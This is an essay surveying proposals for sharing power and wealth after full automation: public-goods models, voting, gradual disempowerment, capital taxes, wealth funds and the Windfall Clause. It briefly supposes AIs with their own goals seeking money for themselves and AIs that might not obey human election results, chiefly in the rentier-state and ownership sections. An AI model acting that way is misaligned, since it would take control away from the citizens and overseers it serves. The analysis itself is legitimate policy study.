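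Forethought concludes that we should spread power widely, but keep a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. It would also accept a small number of such governments. If individual owners had complete control of their galaxies, or millions of independent states shared the universe, most of the money would probably go to private projects.

How widely power needs to be spread depends on how much people prefer their own projects to the shared good. In the model, cooperation achieves nothing with fewer than five billion equal owners, because each owner values a dollar for a private project five billion times as much as a dollar for the shared good. Forethought thinks a ratio of a few thousand or a few million is quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If the ratio is a thousand, a few thousand equal owners would be enough.

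Unequal ownership makes agreement harder. If a tax takes the same percentage of everyone's wealth, the richest pay the most but get the same benefit as everyone else. In the model, anyone with more than about $20,000, or twice the average, would lose from such a tax. But if people preferred private projects to the shared goal by a factor of only a million, the tax would benefit anyone who owned less than about a millionth of the world's wealth, or $100 million. The argument therefore supports avoiding extreme concentration, but not necessarily equal shares.

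If Forethought is right, rich people's generosity could matter less when they decide together than when each decides alone. In the model, if everyone cared twice as much about the shared good, its funding would rise only from $99 trillion to $99.75 trillion. If everyone instead cared 60% less, they would spend nothing on it, even acting together. People need to care enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but beyond that point, what they agree to fund matters more than how much they care.

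### Why voluntary agreements struggle

All 10 billion people would gain by paying together, but each would gain even more if only the others paid. Suppose one person keeps the $9,900 he owes. The shared good shrinks by $9,900, which lowers his utility by 0.00000005 points. He spends the money on more basics and a private project, and his utility rises from 505 to 755. This is called free-riding. If everyone free-rides, each person's utility returns to 260, and anyone who pays when no one else does will have a utility of only about 10.

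Praise and disapproval can discourage free-riding. But Forethought expects this social pressure to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people, which may leave out most of those who need to cooperate. Communities can also end up enforcing arbitrary norms that are hard to renegotiate.

People could instead sign an assurance contract, which makes them pay only if enough others sign. This helps people who would contribute but don't want to waste money on a project that fails. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but the contract fails if even one person refuses or misunderstands it. If it requires only 90%, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without her.

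Forethought gives an example of a thousand people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. The contract takes $1 from each signatory if at least 900 sign. If it succeeds, the first $900 is worth $9 to each person. A person's signature determines whether the contract succeeds only if exactly 899 others sign, and she then gains $8. If 900 or more others sign, her signature costs her $1 and doesn't affect whether the contract succeeds. When everyone signs with the same probability and nobody can gain by changing her decision, that probability is about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

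A larger group is more likely to succeed if its members value the shared good just as much, because each of them gains more when more people pay. But the gains usually have to be enormous. With 100 million people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the chance of success is only 0.001%, even though each signatory would get $900 of value for $1 if it succeeded. Nobody signing is also always an equilibrium, because one signature is useless if no one else signs.

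Other voluntary schemes have similar problems. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small amount if too few people sign, but people can still decline to sign and hope that enough others do. Quadratic funding encourages donations by matching them, but someone has to provide the matching money. *Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano 2020) proposes a norm for voluntary contributions under which newcomers who ignore the norm can't make the original group worse off. The norm rests on simplifying assumptions about people's preferences and may be open to manipulation without them. Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, and thinks one of them might work.

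Advanced technology could make contracts easier to enforce but also create new ways to free-ride. Suppose someone could edit his values, and expected an AI to offer a contract to fund happy civilisations to everyone who cared about them. He could stop caring before the offer came, so that the AI left him out and the others paid for what he used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The AI could announce in advance that the contract would fail unless everyone who had ever cared about happy civilisations signed it, but people might edit their values before the announcement. Forethought therefore prefers taxation for now, even though taxes also force people to pay for goods they don't value.

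A proposal called evidential cooperation in large worlds might make taxation unnecessary. If the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of decision-makers who think much as we do but are too far away for us ever to contact. If an owner pays for the shared good, her choice is evidence that many of them are paying too, and she values what they create. Keeping her money would be evidence that they are keeping theirs, so she can't expect to free-ride. Even a dictator would have a reason to pay. Suppose there are a trillion such decision-makers, and his choice to pay is evidence that raises the probability of each one paying by one percentage point. He can then treat each dollar as if it were $10 billion, so in Forethought's model he would spend almost everything on the shared good. The argument assumes that these decision-makers exist in huge numbers, that many of them share his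 moral goal but not his private one, and that he should act on the evidence his choice gives him about people he can't affect. Causal decision theorists reject the last assumption because they think a person should weigh only what a choice would cause. Forethought's authors disagree about how strong the effect would be.

### When spreading power doesn't help

The case for spreading power depends on people's preferences. The table shows the percentage of all wealth that goes to the shared good under four assumptions.

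| What people want | Dictator | Equal owners acting alone | Equal owners acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people have the preferences in Forethought's model | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 100 people each have utility √*x* + 0.5√*g* | 20% | 0.25% | 96% |
| Everyone spends a fixed 5% on the shared good | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 billion people each satisfy private wants first, up to $5,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

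With the square-root preferences, private spending and spending on the shared good both have diminishing returns. A dictator has only his own strongest private wants to satisfy, whereas a hundred owners each have such wants. Spreading wealth therefore reduces spending on the shared good unless the owners can cooperate. Someone who expects cooperation to fail has a reason to prefer a dictator, at least if the dictator cares about the right things.

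People who spend a fixed share of their money on moral goals won't raise that share when each dollar does more good. If their share is 5%, they won't go above it even under a tax that raises $10 billion for every dollar they pay. Forethought points out that people today behave rather like this, since they rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities do far more good than they thought. A person could behave this way if their selfish and moral sides bargained over the budget and each got a fixed share. But if the moral side valued resources linearly and the selfish side logarithmically, the moral side's share would grow as the person became richer.

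Christiano also doubts that people weigh their own welfare against other people's in any fixed ratio. If a woman gave each stranger a ten-millionth of the weight she gives herself, the world's eight billion other people would together count 800 times as much as she does, so she should be willing to give up her whole future to make everyone else's life slightly better. If she gave strangers much less weight than that, her small donations to charity would make no sense. Christiano thinks people give to charity much as they chip in for a local park, because they want to do their part in a common project. If he is right, the tiny constant weight in Forethought's model may not describe anyone's altruism very well.

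The $5,000 limit reverses the conclusion about dictators. The 10 billion owners first spend $50 trillion of the world's $100 trillion on their private wants, which leaves half for the shared good. A dictator satisfies his own wants with $5,000 and has almost all of the $100 trillion left. This comparison assumes that people acting together would still rather spend their first $5,000 each on themselves. If cooperation made the shared good more attractive than private spending, they would give everything to it. The comparison also assumes that the dictator has no private wants that grow with his wealth, such as vanity or a wish to live for as long as physics allows.

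Forethought thinks linear preferences are plausible, partly because the universe is so large. Even if each extra happy civilisation adds less value than the one before, the universe may already contain so many that one person's contribution barely changes the value of the next one. That person would then value everything she could add about equally. This argument applies to moral goals, but may not apply to self-interested ones. She might still value each extra simulation of herself less than the last, because nobody else is making them.

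### Which shared good people choose

Cooperation can favour a goal that fewer people share. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 point if it is spent on his private project, 0.01 if it benefits his nation, and 0.0001 if it is spent on a good that all 10 billion people value. If he and a billion fellow nationalists each give a unit to the national project, he gets 10 million points. If everyone in the world gives a unit to the universal good, he gets only a million. He will therefore prefer the national project, even though only a tenth of humanity shares it.

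For similar reasons, a government that covers only part of the population may neglect goods that everyone wants, even if its own citizens cooperate perfectly. In Christiano's example, people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their own country and the world. Governments that set their policies separately might send abroad about 10% of the money they redistribute, because one country alone can do little about global poverty. Yet everyone would prefer an agreement that every government send 50%.

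People might also agree to fund something worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers bad, and vast nature reserves in space, which it considers worth nothing. Someone who values wild places in themselves would disagree about the reserves. People might choose civilisations of happy humans when other kinds of mind could flourish far more with the same resources. Once a large group is known to share a goal, others may also find it easier to threaten the group by attacking that goal.

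Forethought doesn't expect these problems to outweigh the gains, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. It adds that if there are objective moral facts, many people may care at least a little about the best use of resources. Even a small chance of choosing well could justify cooperation, as long as a bad choice would only waste the money. Suppose a dollar spent on private projects does 1% as much good as a dollar put to the best use. In the model, people acting alone spend $96 trillion on private projects, which would do as much good as $0.96 trillion put to the best use. If they instead spend $99 trillion together on a shared good that has a 5% chance of being the best use and is otherwise worthless, the expected value equals that of $4.95 trillion put to the best use. But if there is also a 5% chance that the shared good is as harmful as the best use is good, the expected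 value is zero, and private projects would be the better choice.

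## Letting voters decide how resources are used

Taxes can fund a shared good only if the government spends the money as voters wish, but rulers have often preferred to spend it on themselves and their friends. Goldstein and Salib draw on several older arguments for expecting elected governments to do better. Full automation would affect some of these arguments much more than others.

The oldest argument for letting voters decide, which Condorcet published in 1785, is that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. If each voter has a 55% chance of picking the better of two policies, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect this argument to weaken, because voting can't add much accuracy once AI makes each person's predictions very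 accurate. Voters might also stop making independent mistakes. If all 1,001 follow the same AI adviser, the majority will be right only as often as the adviser is.

### Why elected leaders pay for public goods

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, assumes that leaders want to stay in power. To do so, they need the support of a large enough part of the selectorate, the people with a role in choosing the leader. These supporters are called the winning coalition, which might be just over half the nobles in a monarchy and is about half the voters in a democracy.

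Suppose a country has 1,000 adults, and its leader has $1 million a year to spend. She can give cash to her supporters or build a water system worth $3,000 to every adult. If ten generals keep her in power, she can give each of them $100,000, so she won't build the water system. If she needs 501 voters, she can give each of them less than $2,000, so the water system is a better way to keep their support. The water system becomes the better choice once she needs more than 333 supporters.

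The size of the coalition also affects taxes. An extra tax of $100 per person raises $100,000, which is $10,000 for each of ten generals but only about $200 for each of 501 voters. The generals therefore have much more reason to support high taxes that pay for private favours.

This example doesn't depend on anyone having a job, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for the theory to fail in the far future. But it takes the size of the coalition as given. The leader needs 501 voters only if soldiers and officials would stop obeying her after she lost an election. If AIs that obey only her do those jobs, she may need hardly anyone's support.

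### The vote as a promise to the poor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) model democracy as a way for the rich to make a promise the poor can believe. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and the poor get 10 of them. This year the army is weak, and the poor could win a revolution. The fighting would reduce output to 40 units a year, all of which would go to the poor. Both sides would do better if the rich paid the poor 50 a year instead.

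But once the army recovers, the rich can go back to paying 10 a year. Over ten years, the poor would then get 50 + 9 × 10, or 140, compared with 400 from a revolution. Even if the rich handed over everything this year, the poor would get only 190, so the poor revolt.

Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable. The majority can set the payment at 50 every year, and the rich can't cancel it without a coup or broad consent to a new constitution. Over ten years each side gets 500. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, says that after industrialisation all the advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution.

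If machines could put down any revolt, the rich would have less reason to promise the poor anything. Suppose that over ten years the poor get 100 if they do nothing, 400 if they revolt and win, and nothing if they revolt and lose. They will revolt only if their chance of winning is above 25%. If the poor already have the vote, the rich may also find it easier to take the vote away, since a coup would no longer need human soldiers.

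Goldstein and Salib aren't sure that revolutions will become less likely. New technology might give ordinary citizens very destructive weapons, so leaders would have more to fear from them. AIs with their own goals and little wealth might also demand redistribution. But neither would necessarily help most people, because a ruler who feared a few dangerous citizens could watch them or pay them off, and the AIs might ask for money only for themselves. This argument for democracy is therefore more vulnerable to full automation than the others.

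### Correcting mistakes and reaching compromises

Unlike a dictator's subjects, voters can remove a bad government, and they can do so whether or not they have jobs. Goldstein and Salib add that democracies can repair their procedures, for example by amending a constitution or changing the voting system.

Some mistakes in space may be hard to reverse, however. Suppose voters send out a probe at 99% of the speed of light, and four years later they elect a government that wants it back. A radio message will overtake the probe 400 years after launch, but it will have no effect unless the builders designed the probe to obey later governments. And if digital minds on board are miserable, voters may never notice.

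Democracy also helps people with different values compromise. Suppose three equal parties each want a project that is worth 10 to that party and nothing to the others, and each project costs every party 3. Each project would lose two to one in a separate vote, but every party gains 1 if they approve all three together.

But two of the parties could approve only their own projects, so that each gained 4 and the third party lost 6. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both voting and rights that protect minorities. They expect compromise to become more important when enhanced humans, digital copies of people and many kinds of AI have to live together.

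### Whether a state funded by AI would need its citizens

These arguments assume that elections will still determine what governments do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a coup, even if every AI does what its operators want.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them, and that freedom and private property were the most effective way to achieve growth. Once AI does the work, a government can tax AI profits instead of wages, and machines can replace its soldiers and officials. A country that neglected its schools and ignored its voters would then lose little, and might even gain an advantage over its rivals.

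Duvenaud expects such governments to see citizens as a nuisance. If people's only income is a government payment, campaigning for a larger one is their only way to improve their position, and many might become something like full-time activists. Governments could respond by restricting the AIs that citizens use. They have good reasons to stop an AI from helping someone build a bomb, but they might also stop it from helping to organise an effective protest.

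He sees AI advisers loyal to individuals as the biggest reason for hope, because they could warn people in time. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate to prevent it, as with the First World War. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and states would gain more power than individuals because they are better at coordinating. People would still need something like a state committed to empowering them.

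Carvalho similarly concludes that if the rich no longer depend on other people's work, they have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He considers this an unlikely worst case.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that states might lose their reason to serve citizens, but expects power to pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, who could get honest advice from AI and would have a strong incentive to keep control. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For most voters, though, it would make little difference whether a few people kept control or nobody did.

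The notes also suggest that a gradual process would leave time to respond, but that time helps only if voters can still influence the government when they notice the problem.

The forecast also depends on uninterrupted AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. If progress stopped while people still did a fifth of the work, governments would have some reason to look after workers.

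### Oil states and AI profits

The argument about taxes on AI profits resembles a theory about oil states. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, describes a rentier state as one that lives mainly on rent, meaning income from owning something such as an oilfield rather than from working. He gives four conditions:

- Rent dominates the economy.
- The rent comes from abroad.
- Only a few people help to produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it.
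- The government is the main recipient.

In the Arab oil states of the time, oil provided more than 90% of government revenue but employed at most 2% or 3% of the workforce. People paid almost no tax, and Beblawi thought this led them to demand much less political participation.

*Position* (2026) makes the same comparison when it argues that governments should start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to help citizens. Its claim that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is doubtful, since Beblawi describes Gulf governments that provided free or very cheap education and health care, and often a job. The Gulf is better evidence that a government can be generous to people who have little control over it. Citizens of a state that lived on AI profits might be very comfortable but have no say in what happens to other galaxies.

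Goldstein and Salib reply that a state funded by taxes on private AI companies wouldn't meet Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. Beblawi says that rent from inside the country, however large, doesn't make a state a rentier state. Gulf governments also own their oil, whereas a government that taxed private AI companies would depend on the companies' owners to pay. If the owners refused or shut down production, the government would lose revenue, as it does now when workers strike. Norway's government controls a large oil industry, but it needs voters' consent and private companies' help, and it still responds to its citizens.

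The definition supports their reply less than it seems to. Beblawi excluded domestic rent because it can't last without a productive economy at home, and in 1987 such an economy required a large class of productive people. A fully automated economy could be productive without them. Domestic AI profits would then resemble oil income in the way that matters most here, because the government would need very few citizens to generate those profits.

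Norway isn't a close comparison either. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. It is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a large income from natural resources, but it doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs workers.

### Who owns the AI

The threat to withhold taxes gives power only to people who own something worth taxing. If AI income were distributed like Americans' holdings of public stock, the richest tenth would receive 93% of it. With a single tax rate, the other 90% of people could withhold only 7% of the revenue from taxing it.

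Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread the ownership of AI, so the government would depend on many citizens. It would also keep people as the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what people want. But none of this can happen unless the government already responds to voters. Broad ownership and responsive government could sustain each other, and so could narrow ownership and unresponsive government.

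They also argue that narrow ownership might not matter in a democracy. If one private company owned all the AI, a majority could elect leaders who would seize the company and share the proceeds. Beblawi describes a similar contest over rent, in which the few people who control it may use their wealth to seize political power, or political leaders may take the rent from them. If political leaders took the AI company, the government would own the AI and no longer need taxpayers. Goldstein and Salib themselves say it is easy to see why an oil state that doesn't need taxpayers might stop caring what its citizens think.

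They list four possible patterns of ownership but don't work out what each would mean for voters. The table gives the most likely implications.

| Who owns the AI | Whom the government needs for revenue | What voters would have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The government owns one dominant AI | The few people who operate it | Operators who obey election results |
| A few companies own competing AIs | A few owners | A government that can tax the owners and still answers to voters |
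| Citizens own many cheap, capable AIs | A large part of the population | Their own power to withhold revenue |
| AIs own themselves | The AIs | AIs that accept the results of human elections |

Goldstein and Salib's reply is strong only if ordinary citizens own much of the AI that does the work and can switch it off. Legal ownership gives them no leverage if the government controls it. Under the other three patterns, elections matter only as long as whoever controls the most capable AIs obeys the winner.

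### AI voters

AIs might also vote. Goldstein and Salib think markets could adapt to AI participants fairly easily, but that adapting democracy would be harder. Raising a human voter is expensive, and parents have little control over how their children will vote. Someone could create AI voters much more cheaply and design them to share her politics.

Suppose every AI gets a vote in a country with 100 million human voters, and creating an AI voter costs $100. One person could then outvote everyone else for a little over $10 billion. If several people tried, the one who could afford the most computing power would win. Leaders would no longer need to provide public goods to win over most of the population.

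Goldstein and Salib suggest several possible limits:

- Exclude AIs that merely carry out a particular person's wishes, since that person already has a vote.
- Limit AIs to a fixed share of the total vote.
- Restrict how many new AIs people or AIs can create.
- Require new AIs to vary randomly in their politics, or to hold basic liberal values.

They think many of these rules should be in the constitution, so that an ordinary majority can't change them. They expect all sides to prefer such rules if buying votes is expensive, nobody knows who would win, and the contest could destroy the benefits of democracy.

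The first rule could miss an AI whose maker trained it to sincerely share her opinions, because it would vote as she does without taking orders from her. Random variation would stop her from choosing the result, but a growing AI population could still outvote humans.

A simpler rule is to give AIs a fixed share of the total vote. If humans split 55 to 45, AIs that all vote the same way can reverse the result only if their share is more than about 9%. But a 9% limit could be very unfair if AIs have interests that matter morally. In a country with 100 million humans and a billion AIs, it would make each human vote count about 100 times as much as each AI vote. Goldstein and Salib leave the choice of rule open, partly because it depends on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters.

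### What majorities can get wrong

Even if only humans vote, a majority can ban what a minority values most, as Forethought's essay on convergence warns. Suppose 60 of 100 voters find a new kind of digital mind slightly distasteful and would each lose 1 point if anyone created it, while the other 40 would each gain 100 points. A ban passes by 60 to 40, although it avoids a loss of 60 points and forgoes a gain of 4,000. If the ban covers every galaxy and these minds would have been the best use of resources, it could prevent most of the value the future might have had.

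A constitution could protect minorities by letting people use their own galaxies as they like, but the same right would protect an owner who wanted to torment digital minds. Whoever writes the constitution would have to decide which uses to protect, perhaps long before anyone understands what those uses involve.

Voters may also have little reason to think carefully. If a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $10,000 to the voter, voting for it is worth a tenth of a cent to her. Forethought also raises the problem that she may gain more by voting to show loyalty to her friends. An altruist has a better reason to think carefully. If the better result is worth $100 to each of 100 million people, her vote for it has an expected value of $1,000.

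The result also depends on what voters think they are deciding. Forethought distinguishes procedures that give people what they want from procedures that combine people's best guesses about what is right. Someone might want to fill a galaxy with her own descendants while believing that another use would be better. Her vote would then depend on whether she was asked what she wanted or what was best.

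Animals, people who don't exist yet and digital minds without a vote depend on voters' sympathy, just as they depend on owners' sympathy in a market. Voting can protect them better if many people care a little. If 60% of voters mildly dislike cruelty, they can ban it everywhere, whereas in a market they would have to pay each cruel owner to stop. If only 5% of people care, but care a great deal, they will be outvoted, although in a market they could pay some owners to stop.

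### Equal votes or wealth for a minority with the right view

Suppose 1% of people hold the right moral view, twice the resources would produce twice the value if used well, and everyone else would waste them. If people vote on a single plan for all the galaxies, the 1% will get nothing unless they persuade a majority. If each person decides how to use an equal share, the 1% will control 1% of the galaxies. If shares are proportional to wealth, they will control 10% if they own a tenth of all wealth, but only 0.1% if they own a thousandth. Dividing the galaxies by wealth is therefore better than dividing them equally only if people with good values are richer than average.

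A single vote can still be the best option if persuasion is likely enough. A 5% chance of convincing the majority gives an expected value of 5% of the best possible future, which is five times the value of equal shares but half the value of owning a tenth of all wealth. A vote therefore looks better the more one expects people to agree after reflection, which MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt will happen.

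Trade makes separate shares more attractive. If most people want to live near home, a small group can buy distant galaxies cheaply, but it may not be able to get them by bargaining with its votes. A group with 1% of the vote isn't needed by anyone if the other parties split 60 to 39. If they split 50 to 49, it can prevent either side from winning a majority and may be able to demand a great deal.

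A majority could also vote to give everyone an equal share of the galaxies. The minority would then be sure of its 1% and could trade for more. But the majority would have to give up its power to decide how everyone uses the galaxies, and it would have little reason to if it wanted them all for itself.

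## Proposals for sharing ownership and income

A majority that wanted to spread wealth more evenly could tax owners and pay out the money, or it could give people ownership of the machines. Either way, it would have to decide who gets the income, who controls the capital, how much growth to give up, and how to stop a later government or company from ending the scheme. A government can share income without sharing control, as the Gulf oil states do.

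### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want every country to tax capital, at higher rates for larger fortunes. They expect full automation to make such a tax easier to defend, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and people already see inherited income as less deserved than wages. But the tax would also slow growth more than it would today. Long-run growth in rich countries now depends mainly on better technology, so a tax that discourages saving makes a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. If machines can build more machines without human help, growth depends directly on how much income people reinvest.

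Suppose capital earns 10% a year and its owners reinvest everything, so the economy grows by 10% a year. If a tax takes 30% of this income and gives it to people who spend it all, growth falls to 7%. After 50 years, the economy is only about a quarter of the size it would have been. People who own nothing may still prefer the smaller economy, because they would have received nothing from the larger one. If they reinvest some of the money, growth falls by less.

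Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers while people still earn wages. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4% after tax. If the government takes half the return, they will invest only in projects that earn at least 8%, so companies will have fewer machines and each worker will produce less. In a standard model where workers and owners each receive half of total income, output would eventually fall from 100 to 50, and wages from 50 to 25. The tax would raise only 12.5, so workers would lose even if they received all of it. A worldwide agreement would stop owners from avoiding the tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it.

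This argument assumes that savers won't accept less than a fixed return. Trammell expects the largest fortunes to belong to people whose desire for capital never fades, and they might keep saving at a lower return. The argument also matters less as wages become a smaller part of income, so it is a stronger objection to taxing capital heavily during the transition than after full automation, when the main drawback would be slower growth.

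Getting every country to take part would be difficult. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, she makes all her new investments in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, it will have three times as much after one year. A low-tax country could soon outgrow the countries trying to pressure it. Machines might also operate in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax them.

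Trammell and Patel consider several other measures:

- **Inheritance taxes** would probably discourage saving less, because people care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves. About half of what people leave is simply money they didn't live long enough to spend. But these taxes would raise little from owners who lived for thousands of years.
- **Taxes on natural resources** don't reduce the supply of land, and landlords can't move it abroad. But the tax can't raise more than the resources earn, which is only a small share of world income today. That share might eventually approach 100%, if machines fill all the available space.
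- **A flat tax on consumption**, with the proceeds divided equally, wouldn't discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital alone. It would share income, but ownership could still become completely concentrated.
- **A minimum spending rule** would stop the most patient savers from outgrowing everyone else. It amounts to a 100% tax on saving above some limit, and people might evade it by "spending" on things that are really investments, such as research.

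The consumption tax harms growth least, but it leaves capital with its present owners. Trammell and Patel prefer to redistribute capital because they want to spread power as well as income. If power didn't matter, they say, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds. AI managers could still compete, so state ownership wouldn't require central planning.

### Cash or a share of the machines

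*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares how much control different ways of distributing government money would give citizens over the capital that produces their income. It leaves aside how the government would raise the money.

| What the government provides | Who gets the income | Who controls the capital | What could end the scheme |
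|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Every citizen, in cash | Private owners, within laws that voters can influence | A government that stops paying |
| Public wealth fund | Every citizen, in cash or services | The state, as a shareholder | A government that keeps or diverts the returns |
| Personal capital | Every citizen, as dividends | Citizens, as shareholders | Confiscation, or citizens selling their shares |
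| Personal capital with kill switches | Every citizen, as dividends | Citizens, who can also shut down their own machines | Someone who disables the switches |

Trammell and Ho accept that a basic income could continue indefinitely. Rich countries already support many people whose work earns little or nothing, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. A rich person who evades taxes can expect punishment, because everyone else's taxes pay for the courts. But Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a stronger guarantee. In his interview with Patel, Imas worries that people who can't earn a living and depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever holds office.

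Personal capital gives people property rather than a promise of future income, and dividends would keep coming even if the company moved abroad. But someone has to choose which shares people get. Patel asks what would happen if the government handed out Anthropic shares and they became worthless while an unknown robotics company took over the economy. In the same interview, Trammell suggests buying shares with money from a broad tax rather than seizing those of one famous company. Imas adds that the returns would come too slowly to help someone who lost their job this year, who would also need cash support.

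A government could instead pay everyone cash and let them buy shares if they wanted to. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not. People may save too little, large funds can make investments that small savers can't, and concentrated ownership may endanger everyone. The last reason is the most important here. Widely spread control is a public good, so people acting alone would probably buy too few shares to secure it.

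Trammell and Ho use kill switches mainly to show how far control could go. Citizens with kill switches could turn off their machines, much as workers strike by withholding their labour. But if 100 million people have switches and one in a million misuses theirs each year, there will be 100 harmful shutdowns a year. Requiring many owners to act together would reduce this risk but would also make a strike harder to organise.

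Switches would also have to be built into new machines as the old ones lost their value. If machines lose 30% of their value each year, as AI chips may, those bought today will have less than 3% of their current value in ten years. Anyone who wanted to take control back from citizens could leave the switches out of new machines.

### Public wealth funds

Alaska and Norway already have public wealth funds built from oil revenue. Alaska pays its residents cash dividends, while Norway uses its fund to support public services. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, which left each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The fund survived, but residents had no guaranteed right to its income.

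To replace wages with $20,000 a year for 100 million people, a fund earning a 5% return would need $40 trillion. If automation raised the return to 20%, the fund would need $10 trillion.

Paying out the returns also reduces a fund's control over time. Suppose a fund owns 20% of all capital, which earns 10% a year. If private owners reinvest everything and the fund pays out half of its returns, it will own about 2.4% after 50 years. Its payments will have grown more than elevenfold, but it will have lost most of its voting power. Citizens who own shares and spend half their dividends will lose voting power in the same way. To keep its 20%, the fund would need to reinvest all its returns, as the private owners do, or receive new money from taxes.

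In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a fund of this kind for the United States in a 13-page policy paper. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal scale policy overhaul* gives the main terms:

- The fund would have national management and would get part of its starting money from AI companies.
- It would make diversified, long-term investments both in AI developers and in companies that use AI.
- It would pay its returns directly to citizens, however much or little they already owned.

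OpenAI warned that the gains might otherwise concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted by The Decoder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI has since announced grants to 14 independent projects, partly to test and challenge its ideas, in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

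These terms would spread income among Americans, but whoever managed the fund would control its shares. The effect on growth would depend on where the rest of the money came from. Congress could still cut the payments, as happened in Alaska.

OraCore's *OpenAI's public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* reports that the idea reached the Trump administration in early June 2026. It also describes a 50% stock tax, a more aggressive alternative from Senator Bernie Sanders. OraCore is a minor technology site, so both reports need better confirmation. If such a tax transferred half of a company's voting shares to the public, the public would share in control as well as income.

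### The Windfall Clause

Some proposals don't need a government to act first. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that became enormous compared with the world economy. They illustrated the idea with these rates, which work like income tax brackets:

| Part of annual profit, as a percentage of world output | Share the company gives away |
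|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. Divided among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each. Even a company whose profits equalled half of world output would give away only about 44% of them.

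The windfall clause would leave the company in control of its machines. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a version in which the company issues shares to a non-profit, which would receive some of the company's future profits. Issuing shares might also be better for growth than giving away cash, which would leave the company with less to invest than rivals that had made no such promise.

Signing costs a company little while huge profits remain unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is partly why American corporate law allows directors to sign. But if such profits arrived, the company would have a strong reason to escape the contract. Having made small payments at lower profits would make it harder for the company to claim that the promise was never binding. The clause would still depend on courts being able to enforce it against what might be the most powerful company in the world.

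No major AI company appears to have signed the clause. A later project, the Windfall Trust, aims to design a fund that would receive such profits and belong to all of humanity. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, everyone would have a share in the fund from birth. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* adds that the fund would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum.

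O'Keefe and colleagues also compared their idea to OpenAI's rule at the time, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they allowed the change. The change removed the cap before investors had come near it, so a voluntary promise to share profits may not last until profits are large enough for it to apply.

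### Selling control around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading control of AGI through share ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments all over the world could buy their shares. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", because investors can already buy shares in several of the companies involved. He is tentative about the idea, but thinks it compares well with the realistic alternatives.

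In his most detailed version, a single American company leads. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, can buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government promises not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it. The company places many of its data centres abroad, so that seizing all of them would be difficult. Another possible safeguard would let several parties disable critical AI hardware remotely, but only if enough of them act together.

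The plan's main protection against the government seizing the company is political, because investors in many countries, including powerful people in the United States, would lose money. The plan slows growth only a little because it raises money for investment instead of taxing investment. But it protects owners better from governments than from managers whose AI obeys only them.

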